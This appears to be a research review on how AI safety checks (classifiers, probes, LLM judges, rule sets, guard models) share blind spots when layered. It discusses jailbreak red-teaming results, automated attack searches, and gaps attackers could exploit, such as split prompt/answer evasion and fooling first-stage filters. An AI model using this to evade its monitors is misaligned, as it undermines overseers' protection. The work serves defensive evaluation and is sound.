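Suppose the toxin question is worded as laboratory troubleshooting, and half of the datasets a red team might produce contain this wording. A check trained on a dataset with the wording misses the question 10% of the time, and a check trained on one without it misses 90% of the time. The question's difficulty, which is the average of these miss rates, is therefore 50%. Two checks trained on separate datasets both miss the question 25% of the time. Two checks trained on the same dataset both miss it 41% of the time, because either both saw the wording in training or neither did.

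If all the harder inputs in the first example behaved like this, each check would still miss 6.8% on average, and the expected joint miss rates would be as follows.

| Assumption | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 0.46% |
| Inputs differ in difficulty, and the checks use separate data | 2.5% |
| Inputs differ in difficulty, and the checks share data | 4.1% |

Shared data explains less than half of the difference between 4.1% and 0.46%. Separating the data would lower the joint rate to 2.5%, and reducing it further would require better checks or designs with different weaknesses.

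Measuring the effect of sharing data takes more than comparing one pair of checks trained on shared data with one pair trained on separate data. Two separate datasets may both happen to lack the laboratory wording, and a shared dataset may happen to include it. In a better experiment, four red teams would separately collect data under the same policy, and researchers would train two classifiers on each dataset, one of design A and one of design B. All eight classifiers would then judge the same prompts from an outside source. Of the 16 possible pairs of an A with a B, four share a dataset and 12 don't. Every classifier appears in both kinds of pair, so a particularly weak one can't distort the comparison by appearing in only one kind.

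If the four shared-data pairs had a clearly higher average joint miss rate than the other 12, shared data would be the likely reason. However many prompts the test includes, having only four datasets limits the strength of the evidence. There are 24 ways to match four A classifiers with four B classifiers, so even if sharing data had no effect, the true matching would have the highest joint miss rate about 4% of the time. The four datasets must also come from separate collection efforts, because random quarters of one large dataset would tend to have the same gaps, which would make sharing look harmless.

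*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes, but does not run, a broader test of the same kind for models that write code and models that review it. Researchers would use the same test cases for every writer-reviewer pair and vary how much the two models have in common. They would then compare pairs by the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected if the two models failed independently. The paper predicts that measured overlap in data, model ancestry and training will explain these ratios better than whether the models come from different vendors.

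Developers who can't train new classifiers could instead group prompts by how many other checks miss them, then test whether two checks still fail together within each group. If they do, that would suggest the two have something in common beyond the general difficulty of the prompts. If they don't, the result would be less informative, because if the other checks learned from the same public datasets, a prompt missing from those datasets would look generally difficult.

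Adding training examples can also show whether a class of requests is inherently hard to recognise. Qwen3Guard's recall rose sharply after Karne trained it on matched wordings, which suggests that better training data can make many indirect requests much easier to recognise.

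## Which kinds of checks fail separately

The easiest way to vary two checks is to build them on language models from different companies, but comparisons of many models suggest that this adds less variety than one might expect. Checks seem more likely to miss different things if they use different information or different methods, though fewer studies have tested this.

### Different language models

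Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On average, a pair of Hugging Face models chose the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions that both missed, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But one pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

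Kim and colleagues used regression to find what predicts this agreement. On Hugging Face, it was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts 74% agreement for two models from different companies if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 60% if both have average accuracy. A developer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get more overlap than expected.

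The measure doesn't transfer directly to safety checks. A check with a yes-or-no verdict can be wrong about a harmful prompt in only one way, so two checks that both miss it always agree. What matters for them is how often their errors fall on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score that covers this:

similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

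Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, that is 9 percentage points above the independent rate, out of a possible 18, so their similarity score is 0.5. The full version of the score uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, not just its first choice.

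Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. They also found that Mamba models, which have an unusual architecture, may not add much variety.

The same study tested nine LLM judges on whether they could identify correct free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. Choosing a grader from a different company is therefore not enough to make it impartial. However, the questions tested knowledge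 and reasoning, not harmful content, and the study did not establish whether similarity caused the higher scores.

### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of model judges. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation (φ) between two judges' errors was 0.39.

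A formula from survey statistics converts this average into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. With the same average φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 2.6 votes. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

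Using judges from different companies again added little variety. The average φ was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46.

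Effective votes describe a panel that decides by majority, as graders often do. They understate how many errors the same judges could catch in a pipeline where any check can block. The best judge was wrong on 282 of the 1,000 pairs, and at least one of the other eight was right on 231 of those. All nine were wrong on the remaining 51, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one pair. A pipeline that blocked on any single objection would also have the false positives of all nine judges.

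To test whether difficulty could explain the overlap, Kohli grouped the pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so the difficulty that people experienced accounts for little of the overlap. This doesn't rule out the kind of difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because sentences that are easy for people may still be hard for language models in general. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same material, assuming that the annotators are interchangeable. People may therefore add more variety than another model would, at least on this task.

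Changing the form of a check's output may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three LLM judges on 5,003 human-labelled judgements of essays, chatbot replies and similar material. Decision models work like classifiers, returning probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. When one of them, Jev, was wrong and most confident, 96% of the LLM verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

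A system that sent uncertain cases from either decision model to an LLM judge was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. Some of the shared errors may come from the labels. On graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with people, which could happen if they all applied the scale differently from the human raters. The Decider is a fine-tuned language model, so it may be more similar to the LLM judges than its output suggests.

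### Probes that reuse the protected model

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because it reads activations the model has already computed. Developers adopted probes mainly to save money, but three studies from AI companies also report gains from combining them with other checks.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for ways to detect requests about biological weapons with less compute. They placed a probe, or a copy of the model with only its last layer retrained, in front of a more compute-intensive classifier built from the same large model. This first stage sent the classifier only the requests that scored above a threshold. The classifier was the strongest single check in the study, but the two stages together sometimes did slightly better.

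A weaker check can improve a stronger one by screening its input. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor, adding the first stage can only increase misses if the thresholds stay fixed. But it also removes false positives, which lets the developer lower the second stage's threshold and catch more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. The researchers think the two stages' errors were uncorrelated enough for the first to remove many more false positives than correct detections. They warn that the gain may disappear if an attacker learns to fool the first stage. The red-team prompts in their test had targeted other classifiers.

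Anthropic's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives more direct evidence about combining different kinds of checks. It compares a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, a small one and another about a third of its size. Anthropic trained all three on the same kind of data and set each to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. The probe's ranking of the exchanges was also less similar to the small classifier's ranking than the other text classifier's was.

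This suggests that a probe can add variety even when it shares training data with a text classifier, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Anthropic chose the weights for each average on the test set, which makes every combination look better than it should, although equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. Rank correlation also covers the exchanges that both checks catch easily, so it does not measure how many they both miss. And the comparison involved only one pair of text classifiers, both built from Anthropic's own models.

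Anthropic then built a production system in which a probe screens every exchange and a text classifier also checks suspicious ones. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious jailbreak, an attack that drew detailed answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At that earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about half the time. These counts are too small to show that the probe made the system safer, though it did make the system much cheaper to run.

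*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares the miss rates of the paper's chosen probe, which reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those of the same model prompted as a judge.

| Kind of harmful prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
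| Requests placed in very long text | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that become harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better on long text and known jailbreaks, while the judge did better on gradual conversations and stories. Littlewood and Miller's model requires opposite strengths like these for negative covariance, and here they appear in two checks that use the same underlying model. However, separate miss rates can't show how many prompts both checks missed.

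Kramár and colleagues also combined the two checks. Their system used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the roughly 8% of prompts in between to the judge. This gave a lower error than either check alone, but the error bars were wide and overlapped. The error measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the improvement may not mean that fewer attacks got through.

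Karne found no such gain on indirectly worded requests. When either check in a pair could block, no pair beat the best single check at the same false-positive rate. One possible reason is that Karne's probes read only the request, while the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also read the answer as the model wrote it. The toxin question may look harmless when worded as laboratory troubleshooting, but the answer still contains the dangerous instructions. The test material also differed, since Anthropic used jailbreak attempts and Karne used plain requests in softer language. Running a probe on Gemma's answers to Karne's requests would show whether reading the answer makes the difference.

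### What a check can see

Two checks can share a blind spot because neither has the information it needs. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and some attackers got past both by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on their own. Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. Red teamers then found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. That is about half the rate, but with so few jailbreaks, the difference could be due to chance.

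*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) kept the same judges and changed only the information they had. Three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, decided whether factual claims were true. The researchers had falsified some of the claims by altering a number or a name. The average φ between the judges' misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as independence would predict for numbers, and 18 times as often for names. The ratios probably differ so much despite similar φ because the judges missed altered names less often, which leaves more room for a high ratio.

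When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference text for each claim, the number of false claims that all three accepted fell to zero. This is a best case, because the reference was always reliable and relevant. With references from a simple search system, the judges still accepted fewer false claims, but they also rejected more true ones.

A safety check rarely has a reference text that settles whether a request is harmful, but it may have other useful information, such as earlier messages or the account's history. A question about a failed laboratory method could look different after several questions about the same toxin. Giving one check this context may make the checks differ more than running a second model on the same isolated message would, but the factuality experiment doesn't test that directly.

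### Hand-written rules and LLM judges

Yang compared very different kinds of checks on AI agents, which can run commands, edit files and change cloud settings. Before an agent acts, a check can allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 hand-written rules that look for particular patterns in the text of an action. The other four were the LLM judges GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The judges did not see the human-written description of each action, which often gave away the answer.

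The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1.4% of actions, close to the 1.3%, or 7 actions, that both actually missed. Haiku also missed 10.5%. Independence would predict a joint miss rate of 1.1% for Haiku and Opus, but both missed the same 5.2%, or 29 actions. Pairing Opus with the rules instead of Haiku therefore cut joint misses by about three quarters, even though the rules missed more actions than Haiku did.

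These figures count a referral to human review as a catch. The next table counts it as a miss and covers all ten pairs.

| Pair | Joint misses expected under independence | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Rules and Haiku | 11 | 14 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 11 | 32 |
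| Haiku and Opus | 8 | 35 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 15 | 52 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 12 | 53 |

Every pair of judges missed at least three times as many actions together as they would have if their misses were independent. Every pair that included the rules missed close to the number expected under independence. Two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers, and the rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. The median φ was 0.43 for two judges and 0.01 for the rules with a judge.

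Using judges from different companies again made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the actions, and φ between its misses and those of the other four judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, compared with 0.06 for the rules. The overall pattern also appeared when Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, but individual scores were less stable. The Sonnet judge wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another, though both were recorded as using the same version.

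The difference probably arises because a rule matches literal text and does not interpret the purpose of an action. It will flag a dangerous command even if the surrounding text makes it seem routine, but it will miss an equally dangerous one that nobody listed. An LLM judge tends to have the opposite strengths. Yang measured only the verdicts and did not test this explanation.

### Limits of the evidence for rules

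The rules had a low miss rate only on the collections their developers had used to improve them. The 560 actions came from three collections. The developers had tuned the rules on the first and added new rules whenever the second exposed a gap, and the rules missed about 6% of the actions in each. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases and other subjects that the rules did not target, and the rules missed 46 of its 87 actions, or 52.9%. A check with that miss rate would stop only about half of what another check lets through, even if the two checks' misses were independent.

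Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky scripts from another research team. The rules missed 77% of the scripts, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rules' misses no longer looked independent of each judge's, falling about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Pairs of judges were much closer to complete overlap, so the rules still added more variety than another judge did.

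Yang did not establish independence even on the original 560 actions, because none of the pairs that included the rules passed the planned equivalence test. The separate collections were also too small on their own to confirm the difference between rules and judges.

Yang also could not determine how much of the judges' overlap comes from some actions being harder than others. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it, and calculated how much of the excess in joint misses this score explained. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess with reviews counted as catches, and 62% with reviews counted as misses. Adding the rules to the score lowered these figures to 32% and 48%. The rules' misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for a judge, so including them made the score a worse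 measure of difficulty.

The estimate therefore ranges from 32% to 62%, and the data can't show which figure is right. A poor measure of difficulty leaves more of the overlap unexplained, so the unexplained part isn't evidence of a shared cause such as training data. Yang tested one cause, commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording, and found that pairs of judges missed these together less often than other actions of similar difficulty. There were very few such joint misses, so the test could rule out only a strong effect.

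In this study, nobody was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves the judge as the only protection. Rules may also work less well on conversations than on commands. Deleting a database requires one of a limited number of commands, but a user can ask how to make a toxin in many ways, and a request phrased as a laboratory question might contain no word that a rule could block without also blocking legitimate questions.

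### Why accuracy alone doesn't predict what a check adds

A new check adds protection only when it catches harmful cases that the existing checks miss, so making it more accurate may not make the pipeline safer.

Yang tested this by adding a fourth check to each possible trio of the four judges. With reviews counted as misses, the four trios missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 of the 560 actions. That makes 98 misses in total, with many actions counted more than once. The table shows how many of the 98 each added check caught.

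| Added check | Its own miss rate | Caught, of the trios' 98 misses |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules plus extra ones for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules were about as accurate as a judge but caught almost four times as many of the trios' misses. The extra cloud rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the trios' remaining misses, because all four judges had already caught every action in the cloud collection that those rules newly blocked. The list of forbidden patterns missed six in seven harmful actions but caught 9 of the trios' 98 misses.

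The extra cloud rules also made the rules look less independent. With reviews counted as catches, the rules' misses in the cloud collection fell from 46 to 29, but the number they shared with each judge stayed the same. The shared misses became a larger fraction of the total, so φ rose with every judge. The pipeline stopped exactly the same harmful actions as before, though a developer might think it had become worse from the correlation alone, or better from the rules' accuracy alone.

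The advantage of the rules over another judge depends partly on whether sending an action to review counts as catching it. If it does, the rules caught 31 of the trios' misses and the remaining judge caught 21. GPT-5.5 sent many actions to review, so each trio that included it missed only five by this count, leaving little for a new check to catch. Most of the rules' additional catches came from the trio without GPT-5.5.

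To choose between candidate checks, a developer can collect harmful cases that the current checks miss and test the candidates on those. With reviews counted as misses, the trio without GPT-5.5 missed 32 actions, of which the rules caught 28 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. A difference that large is clear even in a small sample, but comparing candidates with closer results would take more cases. The developer also has to test each candidate on harmless cases, because a check can catch many of the others' misses just by flagging a lot. Yang's rules wrongly flagged 17 (about 7%) of the 246 harmless actions in the second and third collections, which could be too many for an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day.

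## What happens when checks are assembled into one pipeline

The effect of correlated misses depends on how a developer connects the checks. If any check can block a request, shared misses let more harmful requests through. If a stronger check reads only the requests that a low-compute check flags, a harmful request gets through when either check misses it, so shared misses reduce the number that get through.

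### Two ways to connect the same checks

In the earlier example, two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If either check can block a request on its own, 10 requests get through when the misses are independent and 50 get through when half of each check's misses are shared.

Now suppose the pipeline blocks a request only if both checks flag it, and the second check reads only what the first has flagged. The first check lets 100 harmful requests through. The second reads the other 900 and, if its misses are independent of the first's, misses 90 of them, so 190 harmful requests get through in total. If the two checks share 50 misses, the second misses only 50 of the 900, and the total is 150.

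False alarms follow the opposite pattern. In the table, each check also flags 2% of harmless requests. In the last column, the checks share half of their misses and half of their false alarms.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed if either check can block | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed if both must flag | 19% | 15% |
| Harmless requests blocked if either check can block | 3.96% | 3% |
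| Harmless requests blocked if both must flag | 0.04% | 1% |

For any two checks that must both flag a request:

share of harmful requests missed = (first miss rate) + (second miss rate) − (joint miss rate)

Even if the two checks missed exactly the same requests, this design would still miss 10%, as many as either check alone. Correlation reduces the extra misses caused by requiring both flags, but the pair can't catch more than the weaker check would alone.

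The two designs also depend on different properties of the second check. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that a positively correlated second test catches more of the cases that the first test flagged and fewer of those it missed. In the correlated example, the second check catches 94% of the harmful requests that the first flags but only 50% of those it misses, so its overall recall of 90% is the wrong figure to use for either design.

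*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a positive result on either of two tests flags the patient. A group of 1,309 patients took the same test twice for blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 129 of the other 1,299 patients. If errors were independent, we would expect the two tests together to find 99% of cancers and wrongly flag about 245 patients. The second test found no more cancers, and the two together wrongly flagged 177 patients. Ten cancers are too few to draw firm conclusions about misses, but the overlap in false alarms is clear.

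### Cheap checks in front of stronger ones

Developers who require both checks to flag a request usually do so to reduce computation and avoid false alarms. They can limit the extra misses by making the first check very sensitive. If it misses 1% of harmful requests and the second misses 10%, the pipeline misses between 10% and 11%, however much the misses overlap.

Cunningham and colleagues took this approach in their two-stage system, which had no probe. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming, which meant sending about 10% of traffic to the second stage. In their later production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on were flagged.

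A first stage tuned on known attacks may be much less sensitive to new ones. If it misses 30% of a new kind of attack, the pipeline misses at least 30% too, because the second check sees only the traffic that the first stage flags. A developer can look for these misses by also sending the second check a random sample of unflagged traffic.

In the combined system that Kramár and colleagues tested, only cases where the first check is uncertain go to the second. A confident mistake by the first check is therefore final, whether it clears a harmful request or blocks a harmless one.

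Test results and the costs reported with them need to come from the same design. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes an earlier implementation that counted a detection if either check flagged a request, but calculated the cost as if the second check ran only on requests the first had flagged, so no single system could have had both figures.

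### Seven safeguards on two older models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed (2026) studied a pipeline in which any one safeguard can stop an attack. They protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- two text filters, one for improbable text and one for unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
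- two probes, one on a middle layer of the protected model and one on an earlier layer
- a refusal prompt, which primes the model to decline harmful requests
- a voting method, which has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt, then returns a refusal or an answer depending on which is more common

An automated search revised a prompt for each of 100 harmful behaviours until it ran out of attempts. The researchers ran the search three times against each safeguard and three times against the model with no safeguard.

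The safeguards were tested in three ways. Attacking each safeguard separately shows whether an attacker can get the same behaviours past each safeguard in a pair. Running all the safeguards on one set of prompts shows whether they fail on the same prompts. Attacking the assembled stack shows what gets through when all the safeguards are running.

The attack succeeded 74% of the time on unprotected Vicuna. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the voting method cut it to 65%. Each of the other five safeguards had almost no effect, leaving the rate between 72% and 75%.

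### Reaching the same behaviours

On Vicuna, the correlation (φ) between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. Correlations this high could arise without a large shared weakness, because an attack that elicits some behaviours more easily than others will tend to elicit the same ones each time, whatever safeguards are present.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs on unprotected Vicuna with one another. φ between runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a φ above 0.62, but the highest exceeded it by only 0.026, so no pair was far above the level found without safeguards.

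This means that the experiment could not trace the safeguards' shared failures to any particular pairing. It doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently, since 0.62 is far from zero. The experiment was also unlikely to find much, because two safeguards that barely affect an attack will fail together about as often as two runs against the unprotected model.

The researchers then estimated how much of the correlation came from some behaviours being easier to elicit. They scored each behaviour by how often the attack elicited it from the unprotected model. Adjusting for this score lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%.

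A second estimate used a statistical model in which an attack's chance of success depends only on the safeguard and the difficulty of the behaviour. This model predicted an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The correlation that each estimate leaves unexplained is not good evidence of a shared mechanism. Three runs give only a rough score for difficulty, so the first adjustment probably leaves some of difficulty's effect in place.

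On Llama-2, the same adjustment lowered the average φ by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. Without safeguards, the attack reached about 15 of the 100 behaviours on this model, so a few changes could greatly alter φ. After two runs, φ with no safeguard was 0.50, and no pair exceeded it. After a third run, the no-safeguard average fell to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it. The values behind that average ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to support either result.

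A repeat of the Vicuna experiment used a different attack, in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The no-safeguard φ was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the first search method.

### Failing on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one run of each search, 800 in all, and tested every safeguard on the full set. They also sent the prompts to unprotected Vicuna.

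| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | φ with the unprotected model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 1.00 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.00 | 73.5% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 7 | 0.98 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.94 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.65 | 71.3% |
| Voting method | 0 | 0.44 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.07 | 1.4% |

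The φ column shows how much each safeguard changed which attacks succeeded. The first four safeguards changed almost nothing, so their near-perfect agreement is not evidence that they share a blind spot.

Counting blocked prompts can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.965 because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.52 because many of those prompts would have succeeded. Karne's recall on answered requests shows the same problem.

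These prompt-level results come from a single run on each model, so they have no repeated-attack baseline like the one for behaviours.

### Testing the grader

One language model graded all the answers, so its errors could have affected the correlations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave it the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. They therefore had it judge each distinct answer five times and applied the majority verdict to every copy of that answer.

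One run had two full sets of these judgements. The φ between the two sets averaged 0.93, compared with 0.62 between separate attacks. Most of the variation between attacks therefore came from the search, not the grader.

A model from another developer judged the 240 answers that the grader had refused to judge, and found 167 harmful. Counting every refusal to judge as a failed attack would have raised the no-safeguard φ from 0.620 to 0.685, and two pairs would have exceeded it instead of five, again by very little.

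One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdict or knowing which safeguard was involved. The sample deliberately included many hard cases:

- 341 answers on which the grader's five judgements were split
- 197 that it had refused to judge
- 80 chosen at random from its unanimous verdicts

The researcher judged 494 of the answers harmful, while the automated labels marked 402. Against the researcher's labels, the automated labels had 69% recall and 85% precision. On the split cases, the researcher and the grader agreed about as often as they would by chance. Even on the unanimous cases, they disagreed in 17 of 80.

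Using the human labels where available raised attack success by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard, and lowered the no-safeguard φ to 0.594. No pair exceeded that level. The finding about pairs therefore holds despite a fairly unreliable grader, but the published success rates are probably somewhat low. One person's labels aren't enough to determine how low, especially because that person helped design the study.

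### Attacking the assembled stack

Before attacking the stack, a developer could predict its failure rate by counting the behaviours for which the attack got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. This method accounts for correlation between the failures. The table compares that prediction with the results of attacks on the assembled safeguards around Vicuna.

| Safeguards | Success against the strongest one alone | Predicted from separate attacks | Success against the assembled safeguards |
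|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Filter for unusual tokens and voting method | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Multiplying the six separate success rates predicts about 14% for the stack without the guard model. Accounting for shared failures raises the prediction to 47%, still below the actual 57%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

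Chance variation between searches could explain much of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards that separate tests can't detect. The prediction includes a behaviour only if every separate search reached it, and any search may miss a behaviour that another run reaches. With a φ of 0.62, two searches on unprotected Vicuna would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, although each succeeds on 74%. That 7-point difference occurs without any safeguards and is close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the pairs. Six searches have more chances to miss a behaviour, so a larger gap for the six-safeguard stack is also unsurprising.

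The prediction is too optimistic under either explanation, because an attacker needs only one successful search against the assembled stack. To separate luck from interaction, the researchers could measure the share of behaviours that six searches on the unprotected model all reach, and see how far it falls below the success rate of a single search.

Combining separate results is safer when the inputs are fixed and no check changes what another one reads. Yang could do this for agent actions because the rules and judges all read the same text. Only 2 of the 560 harmful actions got past all five checks. With reviews counted as misses, the five checks were equivalent to about 2.8 multiplication-equivalent layers, although two joint misses are too few for a precise estimate.

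### Refusals that no safeguard causes alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the Vicuna stack 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of them. With one safeguard added, the number ranged from 8 for either text filter to 39 for the refusal prompt.

With the safeguards applied one at a time, the model refused 60 of the harmless prompts under at least one of them. If the refusals had been independent, it would have refused about 81, so the overlap should have meant about 21 fewer refusals. But with all the safeguards combined, the model refused 83, including 23 it had not refused under any single safeguard.

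The refusal prompt and the voting method probably account for many of the extra refusals, because they change what the model reads and writes. Together, they may push it to refuse even if neither does so alone. The probes also read activations from the altered conversation. The arithmetic for false alarms leaves out these effects because it assumes that each check gives the same verdict in the stack as it does alone.

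A second test used 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The stack refused 99.5% of them, compared with the 90% predicted from the separate results. These rates are far higher than users would see on ordinary traffic, since both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones. The middle-layer probe was set to block 1% of ordinary instructions but blocked 26% of the 100 matched prompts.

### Results on newer models

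Many of these figures probably don't apply to current models. The estimated effect of difficulty was already only half as large for Llama-2 as for Vicuna. Llama-2 also refused half of the matched harmless prompts before any safeguard was added, and all of them with the full stack, so its results can't show whether the extra refusals would recur. The 57% success rate also depends on a weakly protected model and on safeguards that mostly failed to respond to the attack.

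Even the guard model's strong result on Vicuna depended on the kind of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked with the language model that rewrote its own prompts, 19% of attacks got past the guard, compared with 3% for the original search. The newer attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain its higher success rate.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested other combinations in which any guard could block. They measured how far each defence reduced the success of five representative attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The next table converts their results into the share of the original attack success that remained. The independent figures are the products of the shares left by each component.

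| Combination | Remaining if independent | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on inputs | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on outputs | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Four guards on outputs | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| A pair of input guards followed by a pair of output guards | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Every combination reduced attack success substantially, but by less than multiplying the components' individual rates would suggest. Some of the shortfall probably arises because the figures average over attacks that differ in how easy they are to block. The last row treats each pair as a single component, so it shows only the overlap between the input and output stages.

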